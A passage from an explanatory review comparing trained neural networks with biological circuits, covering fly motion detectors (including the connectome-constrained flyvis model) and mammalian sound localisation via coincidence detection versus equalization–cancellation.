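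The reply works for explaining which images lead to such filters, but it doesn't yet show that animals and networks respond to those images in this way for the same reason. In the efficient-coding theory that Chowers and Weiss compare with their own, whitening removes redundancy and should stop at details too faint to stand out from the noise. In their networks, whitening stops at fine details because training ends before gradient descent reaches them. A network trained for longer should therefore become sensitive to finer stripes, whereas an efficient code doesn't depend on training time in this way.

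Adding noise to the training photographs is another way to tell the two reasons apart. Suppose fixed random noise, added to every pixel, raises the squared strength of the fine component in the table from 0.01 to 0.1. According to Chowers and Weiss's formula, the layer's sensitivity to that component after 100 steps would triple, from 0.05 to 0.15, because gradient descent treats noise like any other variation in the input. An efficient code should instead become less sensitive to the component, since most of it would now be noise.

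## How trained networks come to detect motion as flies do

Image networks develop Gabor-like filters with little help from their designers. A fly-like motion detector needs a more specific arrangement of inputs, delays and signs, and a nonlinear step. Researchers have built different amounts of this structure into their networks, up to the fly's measured wiring, and left the rest to training.

### Learning which products matter

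Bahroun, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2021), in *A Similarity-preserving Neural Network Trained on Transformed Images Recapitulates Salient Features*, built in the nonlinear step but specified hardly any of the wiring. Their network receives pairs of successive frames from a one-dimensional video. It calculates the change in each pixel's brightness and multiplies each change by the earlier brightness of every pixel. Five pixels give 25 products, and training sets the weight of each.

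This training needs no correct answers. It follows a similarity-preserving rule, which means that frame pairs with similar products should produce similar outputs. If χₜ is the list of products at time t and θₜ the list of outputs, training minimises

Σ (χₛ·χₜ − θₛ·θₜ)²

over all pairs of times s and t. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a large number when two lists are alike. One attraction of the rule is that the weight of each connection can change using only signals available at that connection, as biologists expect of synapses.

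Bahroun and colleagues trained the network on random patterns that shifted left or right by a fraction of a pixel. Let a, b and c be the brightness at three neighbouring pixels, with a prime marking the earlier frame. The trained network then computed approximately

D = (b − b′)(a′ − c′)

If a bright patch moves from a towards c, a′ is larger than c′ and b rises, so D is positive. The centre contributes a change in brightness, and the flanks contribute brightness itself, with opposite signs. Bahroun and colleagues point out that a T4 cell has the same layout, with Mi1 and Tm3 at the centre and Mi4 and Mi9 on either side. The correlator lacks this layout because it has only two inputs.

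Physiologists could easily have missed the difference. Adding D along a whole row of pixels gives

ΣD = Σ(a′b − bc′) − Σ(a′b′ − b′c′)

In the second sum, every product of two neighbours is added once and subtracted once, so the products cancel except at the ends of the row. The first sum is the total output of a row of correlators. Recordings from the fly's tangential cells, which pool such outputs, therefore fit both detectors equally well.

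When Bahroun and colleagues did not allow negative outputs, the network learned a separate detector for each direction. On two-dimensional images it learned detectors for four directions at right angles. But every input was already a product, so any detector the network learned had to use multiplication. Training only found the layout, by picking out the products of neighbouring pixels.

### Three inputs and a noisy world

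Mano, Creamer and colleagues took nearly the reverse approach in *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization* (2021). They fixed which points each unit received input from and used training to determine the time courses and signs.

They took 241 panoramic photographs of natural scenes and moved them sideways past rings of 72 simulated photoreceptors, spaced 5° apart and blurred like a fruit fly's. The speed varied at random with a standard deviation of 100° per second, and its correlation with earlier speeds halved every 200 ms, roughly like the turning of a walking fly. If the speed had been constant, old signals would have been as useful as new ones. The network had to estimate the current speed and direction from the previous 300 ms of signals.

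Each unit received signals from three neighbouring photoreceptors. It filtered each signal with 30 trainable weights, one for every hundredth of a second, so no delay was fixed in advance. Mano and colleagues tried three kinds of unit. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the filtered signals, and let [x] mean x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest unit adds the signals and applies a threshold:

u = [s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + k]

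The second kind also applies a threshold to each signal before adding them. If gᵢ = [sᵢ + kᵢ], its output is

u = [w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + k]

The third kind treats the signals as electrical conductances, which also lower the cell's resistance:

u = [(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃)/(1 + g₁ + g₂ + g₃) + k]

Each unit had a mirror-image partner with the same weights but the left and right inputs swapped, and the network subtracted the partner's output from the unit's. The fly does a similar subtraction after T4 and T5. Each network had two such pairs, trained independently of each other.

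Mano and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs and multiplied each unit's output by a random factor that averaged 1. If they had added noise to the outputs instead, a network could have made that noise negligible by making its outputs very large. They trained 50 networks for each combination of settings and analysed the nine that performed best.

### What appeared without being imposed

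With high noise, one pair of units came to respond to moving bright edges and the other to moving dark ones, as T4 and T5 do. In both pairs, the central filter was fast and responded to changes in brightness, while the flanking filters were slower and had opposite signs. All three kinds of unit developed this layout, which Bahroun and colleagues also found.

The threshold explains part of the split between bright and dark edges. In the simplest unit, swapping light and dark reverses the sign of the filtered sum. If a bright edge pushes a unit above the threshold, a dark edge moving the same way will therefore usually produce no output, and a network with only one pair would miss about half of its input. The threshold doesn't fully explain the split, because the second pair could have specialised in another range of speeds. With low noise, adding the second pair more than doubled the share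 of the variation in speed that the network could predict. A third, fourth and fifth pair each added less, which may be why flies have two types of detector.

The split also appeared when Mano and colleagues used drifting gratings, in which light and dark are interchangeable, instead of natural scenes, and when the network only had to report the direction of motion. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve that levels off made little difference.

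T4 and T5 cells respond less to a grating moving in their preferred direction when it is overlaid with a second grating moving the opposite way. This opponent suppression appeared in the second and third kinds of unit. The simplest kind cannot produce it because it applies a threshold only after adding its inputs. If the preferred grating brings the sum to 1, and the opposite grating adds 2 half the time and subtracts 2 the other half, the output alternates between 3 and 0. It averages 1.5, which is higher than the output of 1 for the preferred grating alone. If each signal instead passes a threshold before the addition, an inhibitory input can only subtract, so stronger flicker at that input can lower the average output.

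The trained units also responded to the same kinds of stationary edges as T4 and T5 cells, and different units were rarely active at the same time in natural scenes.

The trained filters were faster than those measured in flies, perhaps because the calcium signals used in the measurements are slow. One flanking filter also began with a brief response of the wrong sign, which nobody has seen in the corresponding fly cells. The later part of its response was 10 to 15 times as large, so the error had little effect on the unit's output.

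The three kinds of unit combine their inputs in different ways, yet their tuning to moving edges is similar. Only the third lets conductance change the effect of other inputs, as a T4 cell does. Matching a T4 cell's edge tuning therefore doesn't show that a network multiplies signals as the cell does. Opponent suppression is more informative, because it at least rules out the simplest unit.

### Why the noise matters

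Networks trained with little noise were less like flies. Their units responded strongly to bright edges moving one way and to dark edges moving the other way, with only a slight preference for one direction. A bright edge moving right and a dark edge moving left are both bright on the left, so these units mostly detected the slope in brightness. The subtraction then removed the large response that a unit shared with its partner, leaving a small difference that signalled motion.

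Subtracting two similar outputs works only if they are precise. If a unit and its partner produce outputs of 10 and 9, and each varies independently by 1 per cent, the difference of 1 has a typical error of 0.13. If each varies by 100 per cent, as in the high-noise networks, the error is about 13. A pair with outputs of 1 and 0 has the same difference, but an error of only 1. High output noise therefore favours units that are already selective for direction before the subtraction. It also strengthened opponent suppression and weakened the responses to stationary edges.

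Separately, noise at the inputs made the filters longer, as Potters and Bialek's theory predicts. A description of the fly detector's task should include this noise, because training networks to estimate the speed of natural scenes was not enough to produce units like T4 and T5, even with the right three inputs.

Networks trained with high noise still worked reasonably well at low noise, but those trained with low noise did very badly when the noise rose. Since a fly must see in both daylight and dusk, Mano and colleagues suggest that training with high noise may best resemble its situation.

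### A network with the fly's own wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built far more of the fly's circuit into their model. The model, flyvis, has 45,669 units of 64 cell types, arranged in 721 columns, and 1,513,231 connections between them. They combined electron microscope reconstructions of small parts of the fly's visual system into one local wiring diagram and repeated it across the visual field.

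Each unit's voltage V follows the equation

τ·dV/dt = −V + V₀ + Σ α·σ·N·[Vᵢ]

where the sum runs over the unit's inputs, and photoreceptors also receive a signal from the scene. N is the number of synapses in the wiring diagram. The sign σ is plus for excitation and minus for inhibition, which Lappalainen and colleagues inferred mainly from the chemical that each cell type releases. Training could change neither. It could change the time constant τ and resting voltage V₀ of each cell type, and the strength per synapse α for each pair of connected types.

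One cell type, CT1, is counted twice because it has separate parts in two layers of the brain. The model therefore has 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages, which together with 604 synapse strengths make 734 free parameters. A comparable network built without the wiring diagram would have about three million, even if it still shared parameters within cell types.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of motion at every point of an image, in 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*. A smaller network, the decoder, computed the estimates from the activity of the model's later cell types. The decoder received only the current activity, so it could not detect motion by comparing frames itself. The researchers trained 50 models this way, without recordings from flies, and compared the results with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

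Physiologists had established whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single model with the lowest task error was right for 30. The models also correctly made T4 selective for moving bright edges and T5 for moving dark ones, while the cells that supply their input had no preferred direction. Asymmetric inputs were not enough to make a unit selective, since the models made only 12 of the 19 cell types that receive such inputs from several columns selective for direction. Four of these 12, TmY3, TmY4, TmY5a and TmY18, lie outside the T4 and T5 families and give physiologists new predictions to test.

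The models with the best task performance wrongly predicted that brief flashes of light would excite Tm4, one of the inputs to T5. The units in flyvis match the fly's cells better in tuning and connections than in physical mechanism. A T4 unit in the model distinguishes opposite directions of motion mainly by the timing of inhibition from Mi4. It does not amplify its response to motion in the preferred direction, but suppresses its response to motion in the opposite direction. This agrees with the voltage recordings that Lappalainen and colleagues cite. But flyvis units only add their inputs, so they cannot multiply them through a changing resistance, as Borst and Groschner describe for real T4 cells.

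### Taking away the wiring or the training

To find out which constraint produced which prediction, Lappalainen and colleagues trained further sets of 50 models with parts of the wiring information missing. They also made a set with the complete wiring but random parameters, and trained only the decoder.

| Wiring supplied | Motion training | Light or dark preference | Strength of direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
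|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | yes | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Complete | decoder only | accurate | poor | poor |
| Which cells connect, and the signs, but not the synapse counts | yes | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Only which cell types connect | yes | poor | poor | poor |

Learning to detect motion probably explains little of the 32 correct preferences, since models that had never learned it also predicted light and dark preferences accurately (second row). The signs of the connections largely determine these preferences. Light excites the photoreceptors, so a cell that they inhibit will tend to prefer dark, and a cell that this one inhibits will tend to prefer light. In the other tests too, the predictions stayed accurate as long as the models had the right signs.

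The models needed training to become direction selective. They also needed data on which individual cells connect, because two cell types can be connected at many distances and angles. To predict which direction a T4 subtype prefers, they also needed the number of synapses at each position. Giving the four T4 subtypes the same parameters, and likewise the four T5 subtypes, did not worsen the predictions, but giving all excitatory cell types one set of parameters and all inhibitory types another made them as poor as those of models with random parameters.

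Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the wiring helped so much because it is sparse, meaning that each cell connects to few of the others. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. To mimic knowing an animal's connections but not their strengths, they trained a copy of each network with the same connections and signs. The responses of matching units had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the median stayed above 0.9 at every density. In flyvis, the synapse counts provide some of this information because they fix the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types.

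### Three kinds of T4c

Even the complete wiring did not always lead to the fly's circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 models by how their units for T4c, the T4 subtype that prefers upward motion, responded to film clips. The three resulting groups had nearly the same average task error. For comparison, Liu (2026) calculated in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a network that always reports no motion has an error of 5.77.

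| Direction that T4c prefers | Average task error | Improvement on reporting no motion |
|---|---|---|
| Up, as in the fly | 5.297 | 0.47 |
| Down | 5.316 | 0.45 |
| None | 5.357 | 0.41 |

In the group with the correct direction, Mi4 units preferred light and Mi9 units preferred dark, as in the fly. The reversed group had the opposite preferences. Both cell types inhibit T4c, but from opposite sides. When Mi4 prefers light, a bright edge moving down reaches Mi4's column first, and the inhibition cancels the excitation that follows. When Mi9 prefers light, the inhibition comes from below and cancels the response to upward motion.

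With the reversal, a model loses only about 4 per cent of its improvement over reporting no motion. One likely reason is that the decoder can learn to read activity in T4c as "down" as easily as "up". A fly can't reinterpret T4c's signals this way if the cells that receive them already treat them as upward motion. The direction therefore matters to the fly's behaviour, but the training task hardly measures this.

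Models with lower task error still tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 50 models. A single measurement from a real fly separates the models more decisively. T4c prefers upward motion, which rules out the other two groups, and the remaining models also have the right preferences in Mi4 and Mi9.

### Comparisons with rewired networks

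If the fly's wiring matters, a network with scrambled wiring should do worse. Two studies from 2026 show that this prediction is hard to test.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained flyvis with different wirings to report the direction of moving edges. When every network started with parameters already trained on the fly's wiring, the loss after five training steps was 0.514 with the fly's wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. When both networks started from the same untrained values, the loss was 0.002 lower with random wiring. Dhiman then tested a stricter control that swapped connections but kept the number of inputs and outputs of each cell, and after five steps its loss differed from that of the fly's wiring by only 0.0003.

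So the early advantage came from the inherited parameters. Dhiman's experiments don't show whether the fly's wiring gives an advantage later in training, because they stopped after 5 or 10 steps, while Lappalainen and colleagues needed about 250,000. The stricter control also left at least two-thirds of the network's 1.5 million connections unchanged, because it made only 250,000 swaps of two connections each. Dhiman measured loss and overall activity but not the tuning of individual cell types, so the result does not conflict with the removal tests.

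Liu examined the problem of inherited parameters by rotating every connection by 180°, which should give a wiring almost as good as the fly's. The rotated network responds to a scene exactly as the original responds to the same scene turned upside down. With the original parameters and a suitably reversed decoder, its median error is 5.36, compared with 5.25 for the original. Liu compared the rotated network with one whose synapse counts had been shuffled among positions, which destroys the layout of each cell's inputs.

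| Wiring | Error with inherited parameters and decoder | Error after 20,000 more training steps |
|---|---|---|
| The fly's | 5.25 | 5.33 |
| Turned by 180° | 7.01 | 5.60 |
| Positions shuffled | 5.74 | 5.47 |

With the inherited decoder, the turned network did worse than a network that always reports no motion, presumably because it confidently reported the wrong direction. It also ranked below the shuffled network in all 50 published models. Further training narrowed the gap, but the turned network still ranked lower in all five models that Liu gave this further training. Because the turned wiring is nearly equivalent to the original and the shuffled wiring is damaged, this test cannot show how good a wiring is.

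Liu did not fully train the networks with altered wiring from scratch, so it is unknown how well a network with scrambled fly wiring could learn to estimate motion. The best evidence that wiring matters for tuning still comes from the removal tests, in which the models had to learn the missing information and Lappalainen and colleagues checked the results for each cell type.

### Changing the task

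The flyvis models had all learned one task from one film. In *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*, Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) kept the fly's wiring and trained models on various visual tasks. The models could learn many of them, but their predictions of direction selectivity were reliably accurate only when the task involved detecting motion. The wiring alone is therefore not enough to make T4 and T5 reliably behave like motion detectors.

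Pei and colleagues also generated artificial motion scenes and varied their statistics. They had expected realistic scenes to improve the predictions, but the direction tuning stayed accurate across a range of scenes. This result and Mano and colleagues' experiment with gratings both suggest that a network does not need an animal's natural surroundings to develop direction-selective units. These units differ in this respect from the first-layer filters of image networks.

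Scenery can still affect which directions the units prefer. Clark and Fitzgerald, for example, trace a preference for horizontal and vertical motion to natural images. In 2020, Reuben Rideaux and Andrew Welchman used such images to train a network modelled on the primate cortex, without a wiring diagram of individual cells. The mouse-retina network had both a fixed task and fixed wiring, and nobody has separated their effects as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly.

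### How much of the match was built in

These networks may resemble the fly because their designers copied it. Mano and colleagues gave each unit three inputs because a T4 cell has three, and flyvis contains most of the circuit before training.

The light and dark preferences in flyvis follow largely from the signs of the connections, and models with random parameters predict them too. The 32 correct predictions therefore provide good evidence that a wiring diagram with signs reveals a lot about a circuit, but very little evidence about whether a shared task leads to a shared circuit.

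Direction selectivity is better evidence that the task matters. The same wiring gave poor predictions with random parameters, and training on other tasks did not reliably improve them. But the task was not enough on its own, since training without the detailed wiring also failed. Even with all of the wiring, some trained models had a T4c that preferred the opposite direction or none. This fits the view that an explanation carries over only under certain conditions. Here one of those conditions, the wiring, is itself a large part of the solution.

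Mano and colleagues' networks are the hardest for the sceptic to dismiss, because three inputs allow other kinds of detector. The researchers describe one whose inputs all have the same sign and delays of τ, 2τ and 3τ, so that motion in one direction would make the signals arrive together and cross the threshold. Training did not produce this design, although it could have. When the researchers trained four units without imposing symmetry, the best networks still always contained two mirror-image pairs, probably because the training data included a mirrored copy of every scene.

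The other study built in the number of inputs, but Bahroun and colleagues' result partly makes up for this. Their network could use all five pixels, or more in some versions, and three were enough to approximate what it learned. Each study left open something that the other had fixed. No network here started with a wide field of view and ordinary units and found the fly's three neighbouring inputs, time courses and nonlinear step together. Training one, with noise and without a wiring diagram, would be the most direct test of whether the problem of detecting motion is enough on its own to produce the fly's solution.

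The resemblance also depends on the noise level, which Mano and colleagues chose. Their high input noise, which was as strong as the signal, is realistic, because the ratio of signal power to noise power in a fly's photoreceptors runs from about 10 in bright light to 0.1 in dim light. The high output noise is more doubtful. In the high-noise networks, a unit's output varied by as much as its average. In recordings from T4 and T5 cells, the response to a strong stimulus is about 10 times as large as its variation from trial to trial, and about twice as large as the variation between cells. Mano and colleagues suggest that further noise may enter when a cell converts its voltage into a chemical signal. If measurements showed that T4 and T5 pass on their signals with little noise, something else would have to explain why the fly's detectors are so selective before the subtraction.

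## Whether networks that locate sounds use coincidence detection

Researchers could compare motion networks with a circuit that physiologists had mapped cell by cell. They have no such reference for sound localisation in mammals, because physiologists still disagree about how the mammalian circuit works. More than one calculation can also locate a sound well, so researchers can tell which one a network uses only by examining its units.

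### The dispute over delay lines

The barn owl fits Jeffress's scheme of delay lines and coincidence detectors well. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* (Encke and Hemmert, 2018) credits Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi with finding such a circuit in the owl's brainstem in 1988. The corresponding neurons in mammals lie in the medial superior olive (MSO), a small brainstem nucleus, and also respond most when signals from the two ears coincide. Researchers disagree about what delays those signals in mammals and how the rest of the brain interprets the MSO's output.

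There is some evidence for delay lines in mammals. Joris and Yin describe two studies that traced nerve fibres into the MSO and found that the fibres from the opposite ear were graded in length, as Jeffress's scheme requires. But these fibres seemed too short to produce the longest internal delays, of about 1 millisecond, and a neuron's preferred ITD depended only loosely on its position in the nucleus.

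In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported that most of the neurons they recorded in guinea pigs preferred interaural time differences (ITDs) at or beyond the edge of the range that the animal's head can produce. Such neurons would be useless if the brain located sounds by finding the most active neuron, but useful if it used firing rates. Suppose a neuron's rate follows 1 + cos(ω(d − ITD)), where d is its preferred ITD, and the ITD of a 500 Hz tone changes from 0 to 20 µs. If d is 0, the rate falls from 2 to 1.998. If d is 500 µs, the rate rises from 1 to 1.063, a change about 30 times as large. McAlpine and Benedikt Grothe therefore proposed that mammals compare the average activity of the two sides of the brain.

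In 2002, Antje Brand and colleagues concluded that precisely timed inhibition creates the delay instead. They recorded from 20 MSO neurons in gerbils, whose heads produce ITDs of at most about 120 µs. All 20 responded most when the sound reached the opposite ear first, some of them at ITDs larger than any the animal would hear. When the researchers blocked inhibition with strychnine, the preferred ITDs moved to zero.

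Joris and Yin doubted that inhibition added a fixed delay, and suspected that it affected only the response to the start of the sound. In the one neuron for which Brand and colleagues published a full tuning curve, strychnine shifted the main peak but not the secondary peaks, although losing a fixed delay should have shifted them all. In 2008 Michael Pecka and colleagues again found that blocking inhibition moved the peaks towards zero. Encke and Hemmert reproduced this shift in a simulated MSO by weakening the inhibition, so the mechanism can work in principle, but they had designed the model around that idea.

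### Reading the same neurons in different ways

Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, criticised both of the usual ideas about how the brain reads these neurons. They simulated the responses of up to 480 neurons to 11 hours of sound, which would have taken more than seven months to record from living cells one at a time. Each simulated neuron correlated the two ears' signals at its own internal delay, and the preferred delays and frequencies came from measurements in guinea pigs or cats.

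Picking the most active neuron gave poor estimates because each neuron's firing is noisy. Comparing total firing on the two sides averages out the noise but discards the differences between neurons. At about 1,300 Hz, for example, the same difference between the sides could mean an ITD of 100 µs or 300 µs. The comparison worked well when Goodman and colleagues calibrated and tested it on the same narrow band of frequencies, and much worse when they calibrated it on broadband noise. For people, its average error was about 10° even under the most favourable assumptions, compared with about 5° for real listeners. For barn owls, it was more than 30°, while real owls are accurate to within about 10°.

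Goodman and colleagues had more success with a method that uses every neuron. They stored the average pattern of activity for each ITD and matched new responses to the stored patterns. This method also works after brain damage. Cats and people who lose the inferior colliculus, a midbrain centre for hearing, on one side have trouble mainly with sounds from the opposite side. If the brain had to compare its two sides, they should have trouble with sounds from both directions. Encke and Hemmert caution that the sounds in the cat studies contained other cues besides ITD.

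Newer evidence from human listeners favours firing rates over a fixed map. If each neuron stood for one direction, loudness should not affect where a sound seems to come from. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, found that listeners hear softer sounds closer to straight ahead, as expected if the brain compares firing rates.

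The competing accounts all include coincidence detection. Goodman and colleagues used the same correlating neurons for every decoding method, and Brand and colleagues' inhibition would change only the delay at which a neuron detects coincidences. A trained network could therefore detect coincidences as mammals do even if it had no delay lines and decoded its units' activity differently.

### Why performance cannot separate correlation from cancellation

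Equalization–cancellation is a rival to coincidence detection in research on human hearing. Nathaniel Durlach proposed it in 1963 to explain why people detect a tone in noise more easily when the two have different ITDs. In his model, the brain aligns the noise at the two ears and subtracts one ear's signal from the other, which removes the noise but leaves some of the tone.

Let L′ be the left ear's signal after a delay d, and R the right ear's signal. Expanding the square of their difference gives

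mean of (L′ − R)² = mean of L′² + mean of R² − 2 × mean of L′R

The first two terms are the power at each ear, which the delay doesn't change. The last contains the cross-correlation that Jeffress's neurons compute. What is left after subtraction is therefore smallest at exactly the delay where the correlation is largest. For a 500 Hz tone with an amplitude of 1 and an ITD of 300 µs, the two calculations give:

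| Internal delay | Correlation | Left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| −700 µs | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| −200 µs | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 µs | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 300 µs | 0.50 | 0 |
| 800 µs | 0 | 1.00 |

Either column can be calculated from the other if the power at each ear is known. A network that selects the ITD with the largest correlation will therefore give the same answer as one that selects the ITD with the smallest remainder, just as squaring and multiplying gave motion detectors the same average output. Noise added after the calculation could still make one method more reliable than the other.

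The two operations are even harder to tell apart when the sound is a pure tone. Reversing a tone's sign is the same as shifting it by half a cycle, which is 1,000 µs at 500 Hz. A unit that subtracts the ears' signals at one delay therefore behaves like a unit that adds them at a delay 1,000 µs longer or shorter. This equivalence fails for sounds with many frequencies, because half a cycle lasts a different time at each frequency.

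Experiments on listeners have the same problem. In 1976 R. H. Domnitz and Steven Colburn showed that, under certain assumptions, models based on differences in timing and those based on correlation make similar predictions about detecting tones in noise. They concluded that comparing these predictions could not identify the mechanism.

### Networks trained on data from a cancellation model

Smith, Sollini and Akeroyd (2023), in *Inferring the basis of binaural detection with a modified autoencoder*, approached the problem by training networks to match human detection and then looking inside them. They needed far more data than listeners could provide, so they generated it from Durlach's equations, which fit human results well for a 500 Hz tone. When the noise has the same timing at both ears, the equations give the advantage of having two ears as

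advantage in decibels = 10·log₁₀[(k − cos ωφ)/(k − 1)]

where φ is the difference between the tone's ITD and the noise's, and k represents errors within the auditory system. With k at about 1.185, a tone half a cycle out of step has an advantage of 10.7 decibels, so a listener can detect it at less than a tenth of the power. Although Durlach derived the equations from cancellation, cos ωφ is also proportional to the correlation between the tones at the two ears once the noise is aligned. The training data did not force a network to subtract.

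The networks received 400 samples of sound from each ear and were trained to predict how often a listener would detect the tone. Two layers of 100 units fed a central layer of ten, and further layers computed the prediction from its activity. Smith and colleagues trained 60 networks, ten at each of six settings of a penalty that encouraged the central units to represent the sound simply and independently. The best network's predictions were off by 2.5 percentage points on average. It also predicted an advantage of 10.1 decibels for the half-cycle tone, although its training data included no ITD that large.

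The researchers first looked for a pattern that physiologists had found in the guinea pig's auditory cortex. It involves four combinations of noise and tone, each either in step at the two ears or reversed at one of them. If the noise has a power of 10 and the tone a power of 1, the two schemes give:

| Noise | Tone | Correlation at zero delay | Left after cancelling the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
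| In step | In step | 11 | 0 |
| In step | Reversed | 9 | 4 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −11 | 0 |
| Reversed | In step | −9 | 4 |

In each pair, the second tone is easier to hear. Cancellation makes the remainder rise in both pairs, while the correlation falls in the first pair and rises in the second. The activity of guinea pig neurons also changes in opposite directions in the two pairs. The best network used six of its ten central units, and the average response of each of the six also changed in opposite directions, although their responses to individual sounds overlapped a lot.

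Smith and colleagues then measured how the earlier units responded to noise with different ITDs. In the first layer, 63 of the 100 units were tuned to ITD, and in the second layer all 100 were. When they arranged the second layer by preferred ITD, its responses to the four combinations resembled the output of a standard cross-correlation program. Across all 60 networks, those that predicted detection more accurately also resembled the program more closely. These results are consistent with the idea that a shared problem produces a shared operation.

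Groups of units resemble the program much more closely than single units do. The correlation with the program was 0.91 when the researchers averaged the responses of units whose preferred ITDs lay within a 600 µs window, and 0.36 without averaging. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation between responses. The window covers nearly half of the 1,310 µs range of ITDs in the training data, so averaging across it could hide large differences between neighbouring units.

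The pattern of opposite changes also rules out less than it seems to. In the table, the cancellation scheme adjusts to the noise, subtracting the signals when the noise is in step and adding them when it is reversed. A unit that always subtracted at zero delay would leave 0, 4, 44 and 40 in the four cases, so its output would also change in opposite directions, rising in the first pair and falling in the second. Smith and colleagues ignored the direction of each unit's change in response, because units in the central layer can have either sign. Their result is therefore good evidence against a scheme that chooses its delay to suit each noise, but weak evidence against fixed units that subtract.

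The tuning curves might not reveal such units either. The researchers fitted each curve with a Gabor function whose centre had to be a peak, and took that peak as the unit's preferred ITD. If a unit responded least at an ITD of 0 and passed mainly frequencies near 500 Hz, the fit could place its preferred ITD near 1,000 µs in either direction. Some units had preferred ITDs beyond the range of the training data. The signs of the weights from each ear would help show whether these units add or subtract the two ears' signals.

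Smith and colleagues offer two interpretations. Durlach's equations may describe what the auditory system achieves through correlation. Or the brain may first use correlation to find the right delay and then cancel the noise, which might be needed for harder tasks such as understanding speech.

### Spiking networks with a choice of delays

In *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025) started with networks that seemed well suited to coincidence detection. The networks' units fire brief pulses, or spikes, as neurons do. Anyone could join the project, and its 31 researchers tried many variants of one basic network.

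The network was trained to estimate how far a 50 Hz tone at one ear led or lagged the same tone at the other, by up to a quarter of a cycle. Each ear had 100 input units with delays spread evenly over a quarter of a cycle. These fed eight hidden units, which fed 12 output units, one for each range of time differences. Training could select any combination of delays by strengthening or weakening the connections from the input units.

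A hidden unit's voltage v jumps when a spike arrives and decays between spikes according to τ·dv/dt = −v. When v reaches a threshold, the unit fires and resets. The time constant τ determines how quickly v decays, so a unit with a short τ responds best to spikes that arrive close together. Accuracy improved as the researchers shortened τ, which at first suggested that the network was detecting coincidences.

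A short time constant would also help by preserving fluctuations in the signal. A unit of this kind with time constant τ shrinks a fluctuation at frequency f by a factor of √(1 + (2πfτ)²). At 50 Hz, a time constant of 2 milliseconds preserves 85 per cent of the fluctuation, while one of 20 milliseconds preserves only 16 per cent. A network that subtracts one ear's signal from the other's needs these fluctuations as much as one that detects coincidences.

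Analysis of a trained network, which had an average error of about 2.6°, suggested that it used cancellation. Its hidden units fired steadily except near one least preferred delay, whereas Jeffress's neurons fire little except near their preferred delay. These dips in firing were evenly spaced across the range of possible answers, and units with this response pattern developed reliably. Ghosh and colleagues compare the strategy to equalization–cancellation because the network seems to subtract pairs of signals and find the point where they nearly cancel.

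Each output unit represented one lag. It received excitation from most of the hidden units and inhibition from the few whose activity dipped near that lag. When the tone had that lag, the inhibiting units became less active and the output unit's activity rose. In the fly, Mi9 affects a T4 cell in a similar way, by ceasing to inhibit it. A model with just six parameters, three for the shape of the hidden units' dips and three for the pattern of output weights, behaved much like the trained network, which has well over 800 weights.

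The output units had ordinary peaks, so anyone who recorded only from them could have mistaken the network for Jeffress's circuit. Removing a hidden unit would reveal the difference. Silencing the neuron for 30° in Jeffress's circuit should make it miss sounds at 30°, whereas silencing the hidden unit with a dip at 30° in this network should permanently remove inhibition and make the network report 30° too often. Participants in the project removed single hidden units, but the result they describe is that removing units that never fired did no harm.

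### What the spiking experiment could not show

Ghosh and colleagues realised late in the project that their networks could not have relied on the exact timing of spikes. Each input unit fired at random, with a probability that rose and fell with the sound. Spikes therefore coincided only as often as expected from the average firing rates, and the network had only one spiking layer that could use coincidences. A calculation that used only firing rates reproduced the hidden units' tuning almost perfectly.

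This limitation rules out coincidence detection between individual spikes, but it does not seem to rule out other forms of correlation. A unit could add the two ears' firing rates and apply a threshold, so that it fired most when both rates were high at once. The researchers mention that networks with only excitatory connections, which cannot subtract, appeared to find solutions closer to Jeffress's. Networks that could use both excitatory and inhibitory connections developed the inverted units instead.

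Networks restricted to excitatory units were about 30 per cent less accurate than those with a balance of excitation and inhibition. Inhibition mattered between the input and hidden layers, where the two ears' signals meet, but making every hidden unit excitatory did not reduce performance. This agrees only loosely with the strychnine experiments in gerbils, because inhibition in the gerbil's MSO appears to shift a peak, whereas in the network it helps to create a dip.

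The inverted units may have a closer counterpart in the lateral superior olive, a neighbouring nucleus that mainly compares loudness between the ears. One ear excites each neuron there and the other inhibits it, so the neuron fires unless the two inputs coincide. Grothe and Pecka regard the MSO as a later refinement of this arrangement. Ghosh and colleagues describe both nuclei but say their units' tuning is unlike anything in natural auditory systems.

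Part of the disagreement with Smith and colleagues may come from how each group described its units. For a pure tone, a unit's response peaks half a cycle away from its dip. Ghosh and colleagues tested phases only up to a quarter of a cycle in each direction, so a unit with a dip inside that range would have its peak outside it. Smith and colleagues tested a much wider range and recorded peaks. The two groups also trained different kinds of network on different tasks (locating a tone and detecting one in noise), so their results do not show that one task favours cancellation and the other correlation.

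More realistic spikes might lead to a third operation. *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* describes a model whose inputs are precisely timed spikes instead of random ones. The units that compare the ears respond when their inputs are similar in both loudness and timing. A louder sound makes a neuron reach its threshold sooner, so a difference in loudness also changes spike timing. A pure cross-correlation of random spike trains would not capture this effect.

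### Learning the delays themselves

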